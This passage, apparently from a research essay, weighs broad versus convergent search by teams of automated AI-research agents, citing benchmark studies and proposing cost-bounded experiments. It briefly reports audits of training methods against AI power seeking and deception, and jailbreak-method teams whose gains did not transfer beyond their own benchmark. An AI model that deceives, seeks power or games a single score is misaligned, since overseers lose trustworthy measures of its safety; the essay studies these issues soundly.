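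The averages hide large differences between tasks because small and large improvements are scaled to the same range. Compared with a single run, the method at least doubled the mean score on two tasks, but on another the mean rose only from 72.6 to 72.8. On a code-breaking task, a single long run did better than either alternative. Still, all the copies ran on the same model and nobody assigned them directions, so a lab can get useful variety from one model just by starting each copy fresh.

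Two other studies found that broader search produced better results with equal resources. *AIRA_2* (2026) compared agents using eight GPUs with agents using one, for the same total GPU-hours. The eight-GPU agents used more of their compute at first to build a varied population of solutions, but later pulled ahead, leading by 7.5 percentile points after 144 GPU-hours. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary evolutionary search with one designed to preserve diversity. With the same budget for checking hypotheses, the second search found better and more varied molecules, equations and algorithms.

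The evidence from FML-bench, a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks, is less favourable to breadth. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents that all used GPT-5.4 and the same tools for editing and running code. A simple agent that kept a change only if it improved the score achieved an average improvement of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the best tree-search agent. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was not significantly associated with its final result. Agents did better when they moved far from the starting code in a few consistent directions. The agent with the most distinct solutions stayed closest to the starting code, so much of its variety may have been superficial.

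An earlier paper on the same benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), reported a positive correlation between agents' diversity and their performance on five tasks. It compared two research agents and Claude Code, a general coding tool with much lower diversity. Other differences between the systems could explain part of that result, and the later study controlled for many of them.

Zou and colleagues also offer an explanation that fits the NK model. The simple agent did well on tasks where small changes often helped, but stalled where most changes failed. They built another agent that searches narrowly until it stops improving, then explores several branches at once. It beat the other six. A coordinator could use the same signal, letting agents gather around a method while it keeps improving and spreading them out when progress stalls.

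### When convergence is the right choice

When one method is clearly better than the others, a lab can reasonably put most of its agents on it, where they can share code and improve different parts of the method. Even the system that Cai and colleagues built for wider search concentrates its effort, discarding three of every four copies after a short trial. A team that converges after a fair comparison has used its evidence well, but its entropy may look the same as that of a team that converged on the model's first guess without one.

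A team can also explore too much. *JANUS* (2026) tests a research agent that predicts how useful a proposed experiment will be. The agent normally adjusts the balance between immediate improvement and the value of exploring as it works. Its results on three tasks fell when it considered only one of the two.

A lab that measures the average result can overrate convergence. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models learned from the results of their own experiments through reinforcement learning. They settled on simple ideas that reliably produced a reasonable score. Their average reward rose, but their best result, which usually matters more to a lab, did not.

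Advocates of breadth also reply that a fixed benchmark can't show the value of directions nobody tried. The August agents' leading methods beat the alternatives on their leaderboards, but those leaderboards cover only experiments that agents ran. A benchmark's measure of success is also fixed in advance, so an agent that finds a better question may score nothing for it. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that scientific discovery has no fixed set of hypotheses or goals, and that reframing a question can be as important as answering it.

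The August audits give some support to this reply. The ordinary and surprising methods for power seeking had the same benchmark score but differed greatly in safety when audited. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also audited methods from different points on the deception leaderboard, rating each model from 1 to 10, with lower ratings for safer models. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. Progress from the middle of the leaderboard to the top seems to have added little safety that the audit could detect. If that is typical, a lab could move some agents to other directions and lose less than the benchmark implies. But the researchers audited only four methods for each of two faults, so the pattern is tentative.

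The argument about untried directions can't justify unlimited breadth, because someone can always name another. A lab can test the argument with few resources by picking a few neglected directions at random, giving each a fair trial, and recording how often one beats the leading method or reveals something the benchmark didn't measure. If that almost never happens over many projects, the lab has good reason to let its agents converge.

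### Long projects with several payoffs

A more decisive experiment would compare narrow and wide teams on long projects that could succeed in several ways. For example, a project on learning from a weak teacher might produce a better training method, a way to detect the teacher's mistakes or an explanation of when such training fails. Both teams would receive the same computing budget, which would also cover planning and failed attempts. The narrow team would briefly compare several methods and then concentrate on the best. In the wide team, a coordinator would keep agents on different directions for most of the project, because the August teams lost their extra variety when agents could leave their directions freely.

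Test length matters because wide teams may start slowly. In *AIRA_2*'s comparison, stopping early would have favoured the smaller setup. Researchers should therefore record results throughout and continue well after the narrow team's results level off.

A test of wider search should also measure success in more than one way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had three teams work on jailbreaks, each optimizing for a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks they had not seen. A comparison based on one score could therefore favor the team that was better at raising that score, even if its research was no better. Independent experts could judge payoffs other than the score, including useful results that nobody had planned for, without knowing which team had produced them.

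Enough runs to test this could be affordable. Cai and colleagues spent between $60 and $250 per run on the 11 cheaper tasks in their study. At that rate, twenty narrow and twenty wide runs on each of ten problems would cost $24,000 to $100,000 and could detect an average difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Longer projects and expert judges would cost more. The problems should include some where small changes usually help and some where progress depends on changing several things together, because the NK model predicts that wide search will help mainly on the second kind.
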